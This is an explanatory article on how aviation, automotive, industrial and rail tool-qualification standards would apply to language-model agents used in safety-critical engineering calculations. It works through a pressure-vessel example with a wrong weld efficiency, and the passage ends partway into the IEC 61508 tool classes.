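# Qualifying Language-Model Tools for Certified Safety-Critical Engineering

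## What tool qualification is, and what changes when the tool is a language model

Tool qualification is the documented process of showing that engineers can rely on a software tool for a specified use in a specified project or setting. Companies use it in fields where they must convince a regulator or outside assessor that a product is safe, such as aviation, nuclear power, road vehicles, railways and industrial plant. Engineers in these fields use compilers to turn source code into machine code, analysis programs to compute stresses and temperatures, and test programs to look for faults. Most of this software is not part of the product, but an error in it can lead to a fault in the product.

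Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, are now joining these tools. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, write that recent gains have made it possible and attractive to use the models for almost every task in engineering safety-critical systems, whose failure could cause severe injury or major damage, but that the models remain prone to errors. Some of those tasks are design calculations, whose results fix or justify a feature of a safety-related design, such as a pressure limit.

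### Why engineers examine tools as well as products

In March 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the operators of five power reactors to shut them down within 48 hours because a design program had combined earthquake loads incorrectly. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) describes the error. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used a program called PIPESTRESS to calculate earthquake loads on safety-related pipes. One of the program's subroutines computed the response to each component of the ground motion separately and then added the responses with their signs, so loads in opposite directions offset each other. For example, hypothetical responses of +100 and −80 units would give 20. Engineers cannot count on such cancellation without a far more complex analysis of how the loads vary over time. Otherwise, they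 should add the magnitudes, which gives 180, or take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives about 128.

The error was found more or less by luck. Engineers at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania recomputed some of the pipe stresses because of a change to a safety system and a wrong valve weight on a manufacturer's drawings. A newer program, NUPIPE, calculated much higher stresses in places, and a preliminary reanalysis then found that several exceeded allowable limits. Comparing every pipe with its drawing could have shown a perfect match without revealing the error.

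Such errors continued after the 1970s. *Computer error affects 11 nuclear power plants* (Nixon, 2012) reported that the NRC had asked the operators of 11 reactors to check how hot their fuel could get during an accident, because an error in a Westinghouse computer code could make it underestimate the temperature. According to *SWE-136*, NASA's guidance on accepting software tools, all software development tools contain some defects.

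A tool can also do harm without introducing an error into the design. If a test program misses a fault, engineers who trust its clean report stop looking for one.

### Qualified for a stated use

Verification checks that a product meets the requirements its makers specified, and validation checks that it does the job people need it to do. NASA's *Appendix A. Definitions* summarizes the two as "you built it right" and "you built the right thing". Certification is a third party's written assurance that a product, process, service or person meets specific requirements, according to the definition quoted in NIST's *Certification*.

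Tool qualification contributes to certification but does not certify the tool itself. Kornecki's 2007 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, gives the definition from DO-178B, the aviation software standard then in use. Under that definition, qualification is what a company has to do to earn "certification credit" for a tool, and it always applies to one specific system on board an aircraft. Certification credit means that the authority accepts something as satisfying one of its requirements. If a qualified tool performs a check that the standard requires, the company can count that check as done.

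Qualification applies to a tool's use on a specific system. According to Kornecki, aviation authorities do not give tools stand-alone approval, and a company that uses the same tool on another aircraft may have to qualify it again, although it can reuse some of the evidence. Qualification can also cover only part of a tool. Companies that had qualified a commercial development package had done so for a single function, such as its code generator. NASA likewise accredits a tool for a specific purpose. An engineer therefore learns little from a vendor's claim that a program "is qualified" unless the vendor also states the purpose, version and project.

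Kornecki also reports that, under an FAA order, a tool needed qualification only if it met three conditions. It could insert an error into the airborne software or fail to detect an existing one, its output would not be verified as the standard prescribed, and it eliminated, reduced or automated a process that the standard required. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, record that the next edition, DO-178C, changed the criteria and came with a separate document on tools, so these conditions are no longer the current test. They are still a good guide to the reasoning. A tool that could introduce or miss errors needed no qualification if someone else verified its output, and companies made full use of this exemption. Kornecki's team looked for qualified development tools and found only a handful, because checking a tool's output usually cost much less than qualifying the tool.

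### How a language model arrives at a calculation

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are short pieces such as words, parts of words and digits. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers, which developers adjust by training the model on very large amounts of text and then on examples and graded tasks. Generating text this way does not involve looking up an engineering code or solving an equation unless the text causes other software to do so.

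An agent is a language model set up to plan steps, write and run programs, and use other software to complete a task. When the model generates a command or a short program, the surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, describes earlier work in which a language model writes scripts for the drawing program FreeCAD and refines them from execution errors. The main test of those scripts was whether they ran. That is a weak test for a design calculation, because a script with a wrong number in it can still run without errors.

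An agent asked for a pressure limit might read the vessel's data sheet, choose a formula, pick out the input values, write ten lines of code, run them and write up the answer. Ordinary software does the arithmetic well, but the agent decides which formula applies and what to put into it, which an engineer used to do. Kornecki describes the development tools of the 2000s as basically translators, programs that take one artefact in and put another out. An engineer can write down what a translator should produce from a given input, but it is much harder to write down what an agent should produce from a paragraph of instructions and a folder of documents.

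Language models also make different kinds of errors from conventional tools. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) describes fluent but false statements, and large changes in output caused by small changes in the wording of a request. A capable agent may well get a routine calculation right nearly every time, but its rare wrong answers will be worded as confidently as its right ones.

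### A pressure limit with one wrong input

The following example is simplified on purpose. A plant has a cylindrical steel vessel that holds gas under pressure. A safety controller, which is a small computer, shuts the process down when the pressure reaches a set limit. An engineer asks an agent for the highest allowable pressure in the vessel, and the figure becomes the controller's limit. The formula is

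P = SEt / (R + 0.6t)

where P is the allowable pressure, S the allowable stress in the metal, t the wall thickness and R the inner radius. E is the weld joint efficiency, a factor of at most 1 that marks the shell down for its welds.

The formula comes from paragraph UG-27 of the pressure-vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. *An ASME-Compliant Helium-4 Evaporation Refrigerator for the SpinQuest Experiment* (Roberts, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) applies it in this form to a thin aluminium window. The code states the rule as a minimum thickness, and Power Engineering 101's *ASME Section VIII Opt In* (2025) reproduces the range in which it holds: walls no thicker than half the inner radius, or pressures up to 0.385SE. The example vessel is well within both limits. Pressure pushes the cylinder to split lengthwise, and the stress around a thin wall is roughly PR/t. Setting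 that equal to SE gives P ≈ SEt/R. The 0.6t term corrects for wall thickness and here lowers the answer by about 1%.

With S = 138 MPa, E = 0.85, t = 9 mm and R = 500 mm, the numerator is 138 × 0.85 × 9 = 1,055.7, the denominator is 505.4, and P is about 2.09 MPa. If the agent uses E = 1.0 instead, the numerator becomes 1,242 and it reports about 2.46 MPa, which is some 18% too high even though every multiplication is correct.

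This mistake is easy to make. Engineers Edge, an online reference for designers, lists an E of 0.85 for welded pipe and 1.0 for seamless pipe, so the agent in effect treated a welded shell as seamless. Roberts and colleagues needed two values in one project. They used 0.70 for vessel shells with welds that they treated as unradiographed, and 1 for the window, which a machinist had cut from solid rod. With 0.70, the example vessel's limit would fall to about 1.72 MPa. The right E depends on how this particular vessel was built and inspected, so the agent can't work it out from the formula.

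At 2.46 MPa the vessel would probably hold, because code committees set allowable stresses well below the strength of the metal. But the error reduces the safety margin without anyone at the plant knowing, as the PIPESTRESS error did. The controller passes verification because it shuts the process down at 2.46 MPa, as its specification requires. It would fail a proper validation, because that limit does not keep the vessel within its allowable stress.

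Real calculations have more parts. Roberts and colleagues calculated internal pressure limits for eight shells in one magnet assembly, ranging from 35.3 to 798.8 pounds per square inch. The weakest shell set the limit for the magnet. Engineers also allow for corrosion, openings and end caps. They normally set the shutdown limit some way below the vessel's maximum pressure, with a mechanical relief valve as a backup. The example leaves out these details to focus on one wrong input.

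### Checked results, relied-on results and generated programs

How much harm the figure of 2.46 MPa can do depends on what happens to it after the agent delivers it.

A checked result is an agent's output that somebody or something independently verifies, every time, before anyone uses it. For the vessel, an engineer could take the weld type from the fabrication records, look up E, compute the limit and reject the agent's figure. Rerunning the agent's script with the agent's inputs is not an independent check, because it would give 2.46 MPa again and confirm only the arithmetic. Checking one calculation in ten does not meet the definition either, because the other nine go into the design unverified.

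A relied-on result is an agent's output that people use without such verification. The obvious case is a figure that an automated chain writes straight into the controller's settings. An engineer who signs a report after only reading it and finding it plausible also creates a relied-on result, regardless of what the form calls the signature.

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, made the same distinction in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Tools may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the agency wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper describes an approach and is not binding, but it applies to AI a distinction that engineers already use for ordinary software. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey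 of a program that searches other programs for errors, also distinguishes a qualified verification tool from a development aid whose outputs need independent checking.

A generated program is a fixed program that an agent writes and engineers verify once, and that then runs without the agent. Here the agent would write a small pressure calculator with S, E, t and R as inputs. Engineers would review and test it, freeze it and use it for every vessel on the site. The person using the calculator would again choose E, and might get it wrong. The danger is that the single verification misses an error. If the agent had hard-coded E = 1.0, for example, every welded vessel on the site would then get a limit that is too high.

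Tan's own case study comes close to this arrangement. In a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing spar, an AI system wrote the program that defines the geometry. Tan used the program in the analysis only after it had passed 23 deterministic checks, which give the same output whenever the input and operating environment are the same. Established software still calculated the stresses, and people made the judgements that the evidence could not settle. Engineers can thus choose an arrangement for each piece of work, and a single project can contain all three. Tan's general point that bringing in AI changes who or what produces a deliverable, but not the need for evidence, applies to each of them.

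In the PIPESTRESS case, the evidence was missing for years, until engineers happened to run a different program on the same pipes. Aviation, automotive, industrial, rail and nuclear rules classify tools using different scales and terms, but every classification depends in some form on whether someone or something else will catch the tool's error.

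## How aviation standards classify and qualify software tools

A company that uses a software tool on a civil aircraft project first determines whether it has to qualify the tool. If so, it looks up the tool qualification level (TQL), which sets how much evidence the company must produce. Levels run from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. Section 12.2 of DO-178C, the current standard for airborne software, covers both steps, and a companion document, DO-330, lists the evidence for each level. The US standards body RTCA issued both documents in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued equivalent versions, ED-12C and ED-215, a month later.

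RTCA sells these documents, but free guides describe their content. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains the reasoning behind the levels. LDRA, which sells testing tools, also gives the criteria in its 2021 briefing, *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular known as AC 20-115D, recognizes the two standards as one acceptable way to show that airborne software meets the regulations, although neither is law. A company can propose another way, but if it chooses this one, it must follow it in all applicable respects and provide tool qualification data on request. The European text, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), is also voluntary. Any alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA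 must approve it for the product in question.

### When a tool needs qualification

Under section 12.2 of DO-178C, a company has to qualify a tool if it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a process that the standard requires, and nobody verifies the output in the way the standard prescribes. A program that formats meeting notes doesn't need qualification because it replaces no required process. A compiler does automate a required step, but companies normally test the compiled code, so they can use compilers without qualifying them.

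The purpose of qualification, as LDRA quotes it from the standard, is to ensure that a tool provides at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. According to Pothon, the committee behind DO-178C wanted to encourage automation, because tools can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. DO-330 turns the benchmark of equal confidence into objectives for how people specify, build and test the tool, and the tool's level determines how many of them apply. A company therefore can't satisfy DO-330 just by showing that an agent makes fewer mistakes than the engineers whose work it takes over.

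### Three criteria and five levels

Section 12.2 sorts tools by the harm they could do.

- **Criterion 1** covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that they could insert an error. The usual example is a code generator, which turns a design model into source code.
- **Criterion 2** covers tools that automate verification and could therefore miss an error, where the company also uses the output to justify dropping or reducing other work. That work can be a different verification step, or a development step that could affect the airborne software.
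- **Criterion 3** covers tools that, within their intended use, could only fail to detect an error. One example is a program that checks source code against a coding standard, where the company counts that check as done and claims nothing more.

The same program can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on what the company claims for it. For example, a program that searches source code for possible divisions by zero falls under criterion 3 if it only replaces a manual search, but under criterion 2 if the company also cancels tests that might have exposed such faults. Pothon explains that criterion 2 is stricter because DO-178C relies on several layers of verification so that one can catch what another misses, and cancelling the tests removes a layer.

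The criterion and the software level together determine the TQL. A safety assessment sets the software level according to how severe a failure's consequences could be, from A (catastrophic) to D (minor).

| Criterion | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
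| 2: automates verification and justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: could only fail to detect an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

AC 20-115D contains the same pairings, which companies use to convert tools they qualified under the previous edition, DO-178B. DO-178B had only two categories, development tools and verification tools. Criterion 2 is the main change, and a company that qualified a verification tool under DO-178B has to qualify it again if the tool now needs TQL-4.

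A company states its proposed level in its certification plan. It can ask for a lower level than the table gives if other activities would probably catch the same errors, but it has to agree on this with the authority. In 2013, Pothon doubted that the new advice on such reductions would be any easier to apply than the old.

### How the evidence grows from TQL-5 to TQL-1

DO-330 divides the work of qualifying a tool between the company that uses it and the developer that made it. The user starts by writing tool operational requirements, which state what the tool must do in the project and in what environment. LDRA adds that these must be verifiable, consistent and detailed enough to show that the tool's output corresponds to the work it replaces. For an agent that calculates pressure limits, the requirements might list the permitted vessel types, the formula, the source record for each input,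 and what the agent must do when a record is missing.

The user then installs the tool where people will use it, reviews the requirements and tests the tool against them. Two validation steps follow. The user checks that the requirements are complete and relevant for the credit it wants to claim, and runs the installed tool to see whether it meets the project's needs, including unwritten ones.

TQL-5 consists mainly of these steps, but the user also has to identify and archive the tool's version and data, and show that people followed the approved plans. TQL-5 requires no development data from the tool's maker, so companies can qualify commercial checking programs at this level on their own.

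At every level, even TQL-5, DO-330 introduced a requirement to analyze the tool's known problems. Pothon concedes that this may be difficult without information from the vendor, but the committee wanted users to find limitations that might reduce the credit they could claim. A company qualifying an agent would have to explain why two familiar problems of language models, fluent false statements and sensitivity to wording, do not undermine the agent's intended use. Aviation guidance also expects a qualified tool to be deterministic, which raises separate difficulties for these models.

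The operational requirements need only describe the functions that the user wants. TQL-4 adds a set of tool requirements that describe every function the tool has and give more detail about its architecture, and somebody must then verify that the tool complies with them. A developer can write these requirements for a code checker, but it is hard to see how anyone could write them for a general-purpose language model, which will attempt almost any request a user can put into words.

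Qualifying a tool at the highest level resembles developing the airborne software itself. The developer refines the tool requirements into more detailed ones, designs and codes the tool from them, and reviews each stage. The developer then tests the finished program and measures how much of the requirements and code the tests exercised. The requirements must also identify how the tool could fail and define its response, so that it does not deliver a wrong output. Pothon estimates that qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as the software it generates.

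Some objectives concern external components, routines that a tool calls but its developer did not write, such as those that handle files or allocate memory. The following selection from Pothon's account shows how the requirements accumulate.

| Evidence | Levels that require it |
|---|---|
| Operational requirements, and tests against them in the place of use | TQL-1 to TQL-5 |
| Analysis of known problems | TQL-1 to TQL-5 |
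| Requirements for every function of the tool, and verification against them | TQL-1 to TQL-4 |
| Review of whether the design correctly identifies external components and their interfaces | TQL-1 and TQL-2 |
| Tests that exercise each external function the tool uses | TQL-1 |

Above TQL-5, a company depends on its supplier for design data. Kornecki warned in 2007 that vendors treat the inner workings of their development tools as intellectual property, and that attempts to qualify the tools without design details would most likely fail. A company that licenses a language model faces the same problem. Even a developer willing to share its files could not supply the usual design data, because the model's internal numbers come from training, not from a programmer working from detailed requirements.

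DO-330 offers some help with commercial tools. The developer can write general operational requirements, which each user supplements for its own project, and an applicant can add missing evidence itself. A company that can't reach TQL-4 for a verification tool can settle for TQL-5 and claim less credit. Pothon describes a company that qualifies a tool at TQL-5, keeps doing the other verification work and finds over time that some of that work never detects an error. It could then use this service history to argue for TQL-4 and drop the redundant work. An agent that reviews calculations might follow this path, but Pothon describes it only for verification tools, and a record that spans several versions of a model would be weaker evidence than one from a single version. A company can reuse an earlier qualification without further work only if the tool version, operational requirements and environment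 are the same and the TQL is the same or lower.

### The vessel limit as a constant in level A software

Suppose the pressure vessel from the earlier example is installed on an aircraft. The controller stores the pressure limit as a constant, and the safety assessment puts the controller's software at level A. The correct limit is 2.09 MPa, but an agent that uses a weld joint efficiency of E = 1.0 instead of the correct 0.85 reports 2.46 MPa.

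**An unverified result needs TQL-1 at level A.** If an automated chain writes the agent's figure into the controller's data and nobody verifies it, the agent has automated a required process and its output has become part of the airborne software. This meets criterion 1, which requires TQL-1 at level A. The same applies when the output is a single number, since Pothon puts tools that generate configuration files or parameter data in the same class as code generators. If the controller were level D, the agent would still need TQL-4, which requires a description of every function.

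**An agent needs no qualification if an engineer independently verifies the constant every time.** But under DO-178C, engineers verify software against its requirements, while the system-level process, which is outside the standard, covers whether those requirements are right. If somebody has already copied 2.46 MPa into the requirements, the software team can verify the constant exactly as the standard prescribes and never notice the error.

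The figure is a fully checked result only if somebody goes back to the weld records before it enters the requirements. Section 12.2 does not ensure this. DO-178C classifies tools by their effect on the software process, and an agent that calculates a limit for the system designers is a tool of system or structural design. The agent can therefore fall under TQL-1 or outside the tool rules altogether, depending on how the number reaches the controller, although the danger to the aircraft is the same.

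The company also cannot simply have the agent check its own figure, because when one tool both produces an output and verifies it, DO-330 requires protection against a single error that affects both functions. A model that misread the vessel's data sheet when producing the figure may well misread it again when checking. A company can, however, use a separate qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated a version of this in which the company qualifies a proof checker instead of the analysis program whose results the checker verifies.

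**An agent used only as a reviewer needs TQL-5 at most, unless the company drops other work.** Here an engineer calculates the limit and the agent looks for mistakes. If a second engineer still does the required review, the agent needs no qualification because it replaces nothing. If the agent's review replaces the required one, the agent could only fail to detect an error, so criterion 3 applies and it needs TQL-5. If the company also cancels a different check because the agent found no errors, criterion 2 applies, and at level A the agent needs TQL-4.

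The same agent could thus need TQL-1 to produce a number but only TQL-5 to review it. This gap makes sense when further verification follows the review. There may be none for this calculation, because tests of the controller would not reveal a wrong limit in its requirements. Since the review may be the last chance to catch the error, TQL-5 seems lenient, and an authority would have good reason to ask for more.

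DO-330 also has a rule for tools that help build other tools, which matters if the agent writes a program to calculate a pressure instead of supplying the number directly. A calculator that feeds unverified results into level A software needs TQL-1. Any tool that could insert an error into the calculator needs the same level, unless people verify that tool's output. The company could therefore leave the agent unqualified if engineers verified the calculator to the TQL-1 standard. That looks manageable for a ten-line program, although the evidence would also have to cover the library routines it calls.

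### Structural and other physical calculations

DO-178C and DO-330 govern software. Aviation authorities use other guidance to judge engineers' calculations of whether a wing spar, a seat or a pressure vessel is strong enough, and that guidance has no equivalent of the TQL table.

The fullest European text is EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a proposed memorandum on the structural rules for large aeroplanes. It is not binding, and in December 2025 EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* still listed it as under review following public comments. A newer industry document, SAE International's *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025), does not cover structural design and modelling. EASA's memorandum concentrates on methods that divide a structure or a fluid into small pieces and solve equations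 for each, but EASA notes that many of its points also apply to other analysis, including hand calculations and company spreadsheets.

EASA states in the memorandum that it verifies only the compliance data that software tools generate and does not approve the tools themselves. It adds that no certification specifications exist for qualifying simulation tools. An aircraft company would therefore have to defend a structural agent's results rather than apply to have the agent qualified.

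Code verification, one of two kinds of verification in the memorandum, shows that a program solves its equations correctly. A company needs it only once unless the code changes. For widely used commercial packages, EASA expects the software developer to do most of this work and keep evidence of it. A company that writes its own programs, or even short scripts to support a commercial package, has to verify them itself. This presumably also applies to scripts that an agent writes for the company, so if the agent writes a new script for every task, the company would have to verify each one.

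Calculation verification applies to every analysis. Engineers check the input data, the simplifications in the model, the numerical errors and the results. EASA's suggested checks include material properties, consistent units and how the model represents joints. At this step, a reviewer should notice that the agent has treated a welded vessel as seamless. Calculation verification comes close to requiring a checked result every time, but the depth of checking varies with the complexity and importance of the analysis, and the memorandum does not require an independent checker.

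Validation then compares the analysis with physical tests. EASA gives commonly accepted margins of 5% for deformations and 10% for stresses and strains, as guide values, not hard limits. It also wants analysts to finish their predictions before they see the test results, so they can't adjust the model to fit. EASA's *Reliability of Composite Analysis*, a conference session description, says that companies designing composite airframes still rely heavily on physical testing to validate their analysis.

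A test of this kind might not expose the error in the vessel example. At 2.46 MPa, the formula gives a stress of about 138 MPa in the vessel wall, and strain gauges on the wall should confirm this to well within 10%. But with a weld factor of E = 0.85, the pressure-vessel code allows a stress of only about 117 MPa in this vessel. The weld factor changes how much stress engineers may accept, not how much the pressure produces, so they could find the error only by checking the inputs, not by comparing predicted and measured strain.

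EASA also expects companies to show that their staff have the training and experience to use simulation tools and interpret the output. It warns that inexperienced analysts can easily produce results that look correct with modern simulation programs. An agent makes this problem worse, because it can choose the formula, run the program and write a convincing report for someone who could not have done any of these. The memorandum has no provision for a tool that takes over the analyst's judgement, so the company would still need a qualified engineer to take responsibility for the result.

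Companies must also keep their records for as long as the design remains in service, which can be decades. They must also be able to reproduce an analysis, and EASA suggests that they may have to store old hardware and software to do so. A company can't store a model it reaches only through a supplier's servers, so it would have to keep the agent's scripts, inputs and results in a form that lets engineers rerun the analysis without the agent.

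## How automotive, industrial and rail standards classify software tools

Under ISO 26262, the automotive standard, car makers and their suppliers classify a software tool partly by how likely they are to catch its errors later in their own process. They can count any later step that might expose an error, and they get credit even for partial protection. The aviation standard, DO-178C, has no such scale. Verifying a tool's output as DO-178C prescribes exempts the tool from qualification, but weaker checks do not.

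ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes*, it excludes hazards such as fire and the release of energy unless malfunctioning electronics cause them directly. It is not law, but most contracts with automotive electronics suppliers require it, as the German industry association ZVEI notes in its guideline *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020). Clause 11 of part 8 contains the rules on tools.

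### Tool impact, error detection and the confidence level

A company rates each use of a tool on two scales. The tool impact (TI) rating is TI1 if the company can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related element nor fail to detect one. Every other use is TI2. The tool error detection (TD) rating is the company's confidence that it would prevent or detect the malfunction: high for TD1, medium for TD2, and low or unknown for TD3. The two ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

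| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. The level describes how a company uses a tool, so a vendor can't "achieve" TCL2. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* calls vendors' claims to have done so confusing and often misleading.

Neither scale measures how often the tool makes errors. An agent that picks the wrong weld factor once in ten thousand calculations gets the same TCL as one that does so once in ten, if the company uses them in the same way. A more reliable model helps only afterwards, when the company gathers evidence to qualify the tool.

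ZVEI uses the example of a program that generates C code from a design model to show the effect of checking. If nobody checks the code, the generator is at TCL3. It drops to TCL1 if engineers fully verify the code, run a checking program made for that generator, or generate the code again with a different tool and compare the results. ZVEI recommends adding such checks as an alternative to qualification, but warns that later removing a redundant tool may invalidate a company's argument.

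Suppose the pressure vessel is a gas tank on a truck, and its controller stores the limit the agent calculated as a constant. The agent could introduce an error, so its impact is TI2 however the company uses it. If an engineer recalculates the limit from the weld records every time, the company can reasonably claim TD1, and the agent needs no qualification. If the limit goes straight into the controller, no later step is likely to catch a wrong weld factor, so the agent is classified as TD3 and therefore TCL3.

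### Four ways to qualify a tool

The standard offers four qualification methods for a tool at TCL2 or TCL3. How strongly it recommends each method depends on the TCL and the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. TASKING, a compiler vendor, publishes these ratings. Siemens reports one change in the 2018 edition, and the last column of the table includes it.

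| Method | ASIL A or B, and TCL2 at ASIL C | TCL3 at ASIL C or D | TCL2 at ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence from use | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development to a safety standard | Recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended (formerly highly recommended) |

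A company that reaches a language model through a supplier's servers would have trouble with all four, though not equally.

Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* explains that to claim confidence from use, a company must show that people have already used the tool for the same purpose in comparable cases. A company could build that record for a language model by using one version for one type of calculation. But the record would lose much of its value whenever the supplier replaced the model, and Siemens rejects the idea that a certificate can cover future versions of any tool. Even a long record is weak evidence if wrong answers could have gone unnoticed. Engineers used PIPESTRESS, for example, for years before a different program exposed its error.

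An evaluation of the development process looks at how the supplier built the tool. A model supplier could usefully document how it tests releases, controls versions and handles reported faults. But the obstacles are the same as with DO-330's design data. The customer depends on what the supplier discloses, and nobody could trace the agent's choice of a weld factor to a reviewed design decision.

Validation means testing the tool against its specification for the intended use. Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, adds that the tests must run in the user's operating environment, with the exact configuration used in production. For a hosted agent, part of that environment belongs to the supplier, and the configuration includes the model version, the standing instructions and every program the agent can call.

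Even conventional tools need many tests. Bagnara puts the number at thousands for a program that checks C code against coding rules, and tens of thousands for a compiler. Testers also need a source of correct answers. For example, *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) describes tests of programs that search control-system designs for faults. The tests use Simulink, the program in which engineers draw such designs, as the reference for correct behaviour. They cover only Simulink's basic features, on deliberately small designs.

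A company could calculate reference answers for the vessel formula with an ordinary calculator. It would be much harder to assemble data sheets and weld records that represent everything the agent might have to read. Still, validation is the method that depends least on the supplier, because a customer can run the tests without knowing how the model was trained.

The last method requires the supplier to have developed the tool to a safety standard. According to the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), AI is built with very different techniques from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so developers need other safety arguments. The IET is writing about AI inside safety-related systems, but a design tool built with the same techniques has the same problem. Newer documents for AI, such as ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440, may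 eventually help. Siemens prefers validation even for conventional tools, because an audited process does not guarantee that people followed it. Siemens sells tools that it qualifies by validation, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its point is fair.

For an unverified pressure limit at ASIL C or D, validation is the only highly recommended method that a hosted model could realistically meet.

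### Who estimates the chance of catching an error

A company can avoid all this work by arguing for TD1. *ISO 26262 – Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, by Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, describes how to make that argument for a whole set of tools. Analysts list every tool, each of its uses, and the files it reads and writes. They then list what could go wrong in each use and look for other steps in the process that would prevent or detect it.

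Each of these steps gets its own TD rating. The best step available for an error determines how well the company is protected against that error, and the least protected error determines the rating of the tool. For an agent that calculates pressure limits, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Possible error | Best later check | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The report misquotes the result of the agent's script | An engineer reruns the script and compares | TD1 |
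| The agent enters the wall thickness in the wrong unit | A program rejects values outside a set range | TD1 |
| The agent treats a welded shell as seamless | An engineer reads the report for plausibility | TD3 |

The third row puts the agent at TCL3, however good the other checks are. If the company adds a comparison with the weld records for every vessel, that row becomes TD1 and the agent drops to TCL1.

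Slotosch and colleagues applied the method to 37 tools with 136 uses in an automotive software project. With the developers' existing checks, 11 tools were at TCL2 or TCL3. After the developers added more checks, 10 of the 11 fell to TCL1 and one was at TCL2. Most of the new checks took little effort. One was to log every compiler call and have the user inspect the log for wrong settings.

The analysis took an average of two days per tool. The paper compares it with a simpler scheme that assigns levels by type of tool. That scheme could classify only 25 of the tools, and 12 of those would have needed qualification. Qualifying the 12 would take 120 days, at an assumed 10 days each, while analysing all 25 and qualifying one would take 60 days.

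These figures show that the method saves work, but not that the added checks catch errors, because the project rated the checks by judgement and the paper reports no test of them. Most of the paper's authors worked for Validas, which developed the analysis software. However, developers who used the tools reviewed the model and rejected checks they considered unworkable.

The analysis is also only as good as its list of possible errors. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch concede in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains* that usually nobody can tell whether such a list is complete, and that an unsystematic analysis depends heavily on the analyst's experience and bias. They propose two ways of drawing up the list. In the first, analysts break the tool down into its functions and ask how each could fail. This would be hard for a language model, which has no separate function for choosing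 a weld factor. In the second, analysts take each part of the output and check for errors such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong". This works for an agent as long as its output has a fixed form. Asking how the joint efficiency E could be wrong, for instance, identifies the error in the vessel example.

The agent's classification can therefore depend on one estimate of how likely the company's checks are to catch a wrong limit. If the company argues that reviewing the report and testing the controller would very probably expose the error, it can claim TD1, and the agent needs no qualification. But, as in the aviation example, tests of the controller would not reveal a wrong limit in its requirements, and a reviewer who only reads the report may well miss it. An assessor who noticed this would insist on TD3 for the same agent, used in the same way.

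The company also has a financial reason to prefer the higher estimate, since it saves the cost of qualification. ISO 26262 sets no percentage that separates high confidence from medium, and Siemens calls the TD rating subjective. The independent review that Bagnara lists as part of the process offers some protection. A company could make its estimate more credible by planting wrong weld factors in a sample of calculations and counting how many its reviewers find.

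Two checks may also fail together. Slotosch and colleagues warn that compilers from different vendors can contain the same purchased component, and so the same fault. A company that has a second agent repeat the calculation should be at least as careful, particularly if both agents use the same model or read the same wrong data sheet.

### Industrial plant: classes T1, T2 and T3

In its original setting, an industrial plant, the vessel's controller would come under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, or one of the standards derived from it. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. *IEC 61508 – Why Tool Qualification* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a presentation for the certification company UL Solutions, summarizes the standard's three classes of tools.

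- **T1** tools produce nothing that can directly or indirectly contribute to the safety system's executable code, including its data. Examples are a text editor and a design support tool that does not generate code.
- **T2** tools support testing or verification. They can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one in the executable software.
- **T3** tools produce output that can directly or indirectly contribute to the executable code or data, as a compiler does.

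CASS (2023), a conformity assessment scheme, lists the evidence an assessor should look for. T2 and T3 tools need documentation that clearly defines their behaviour and any limits on their use. The company must also assess how far it relies on each tool, how the tool could fail, and what to do about those failures, such as avoiding known bugs, using only some of the tool's functions, checking the output or using a different tool for the same job.

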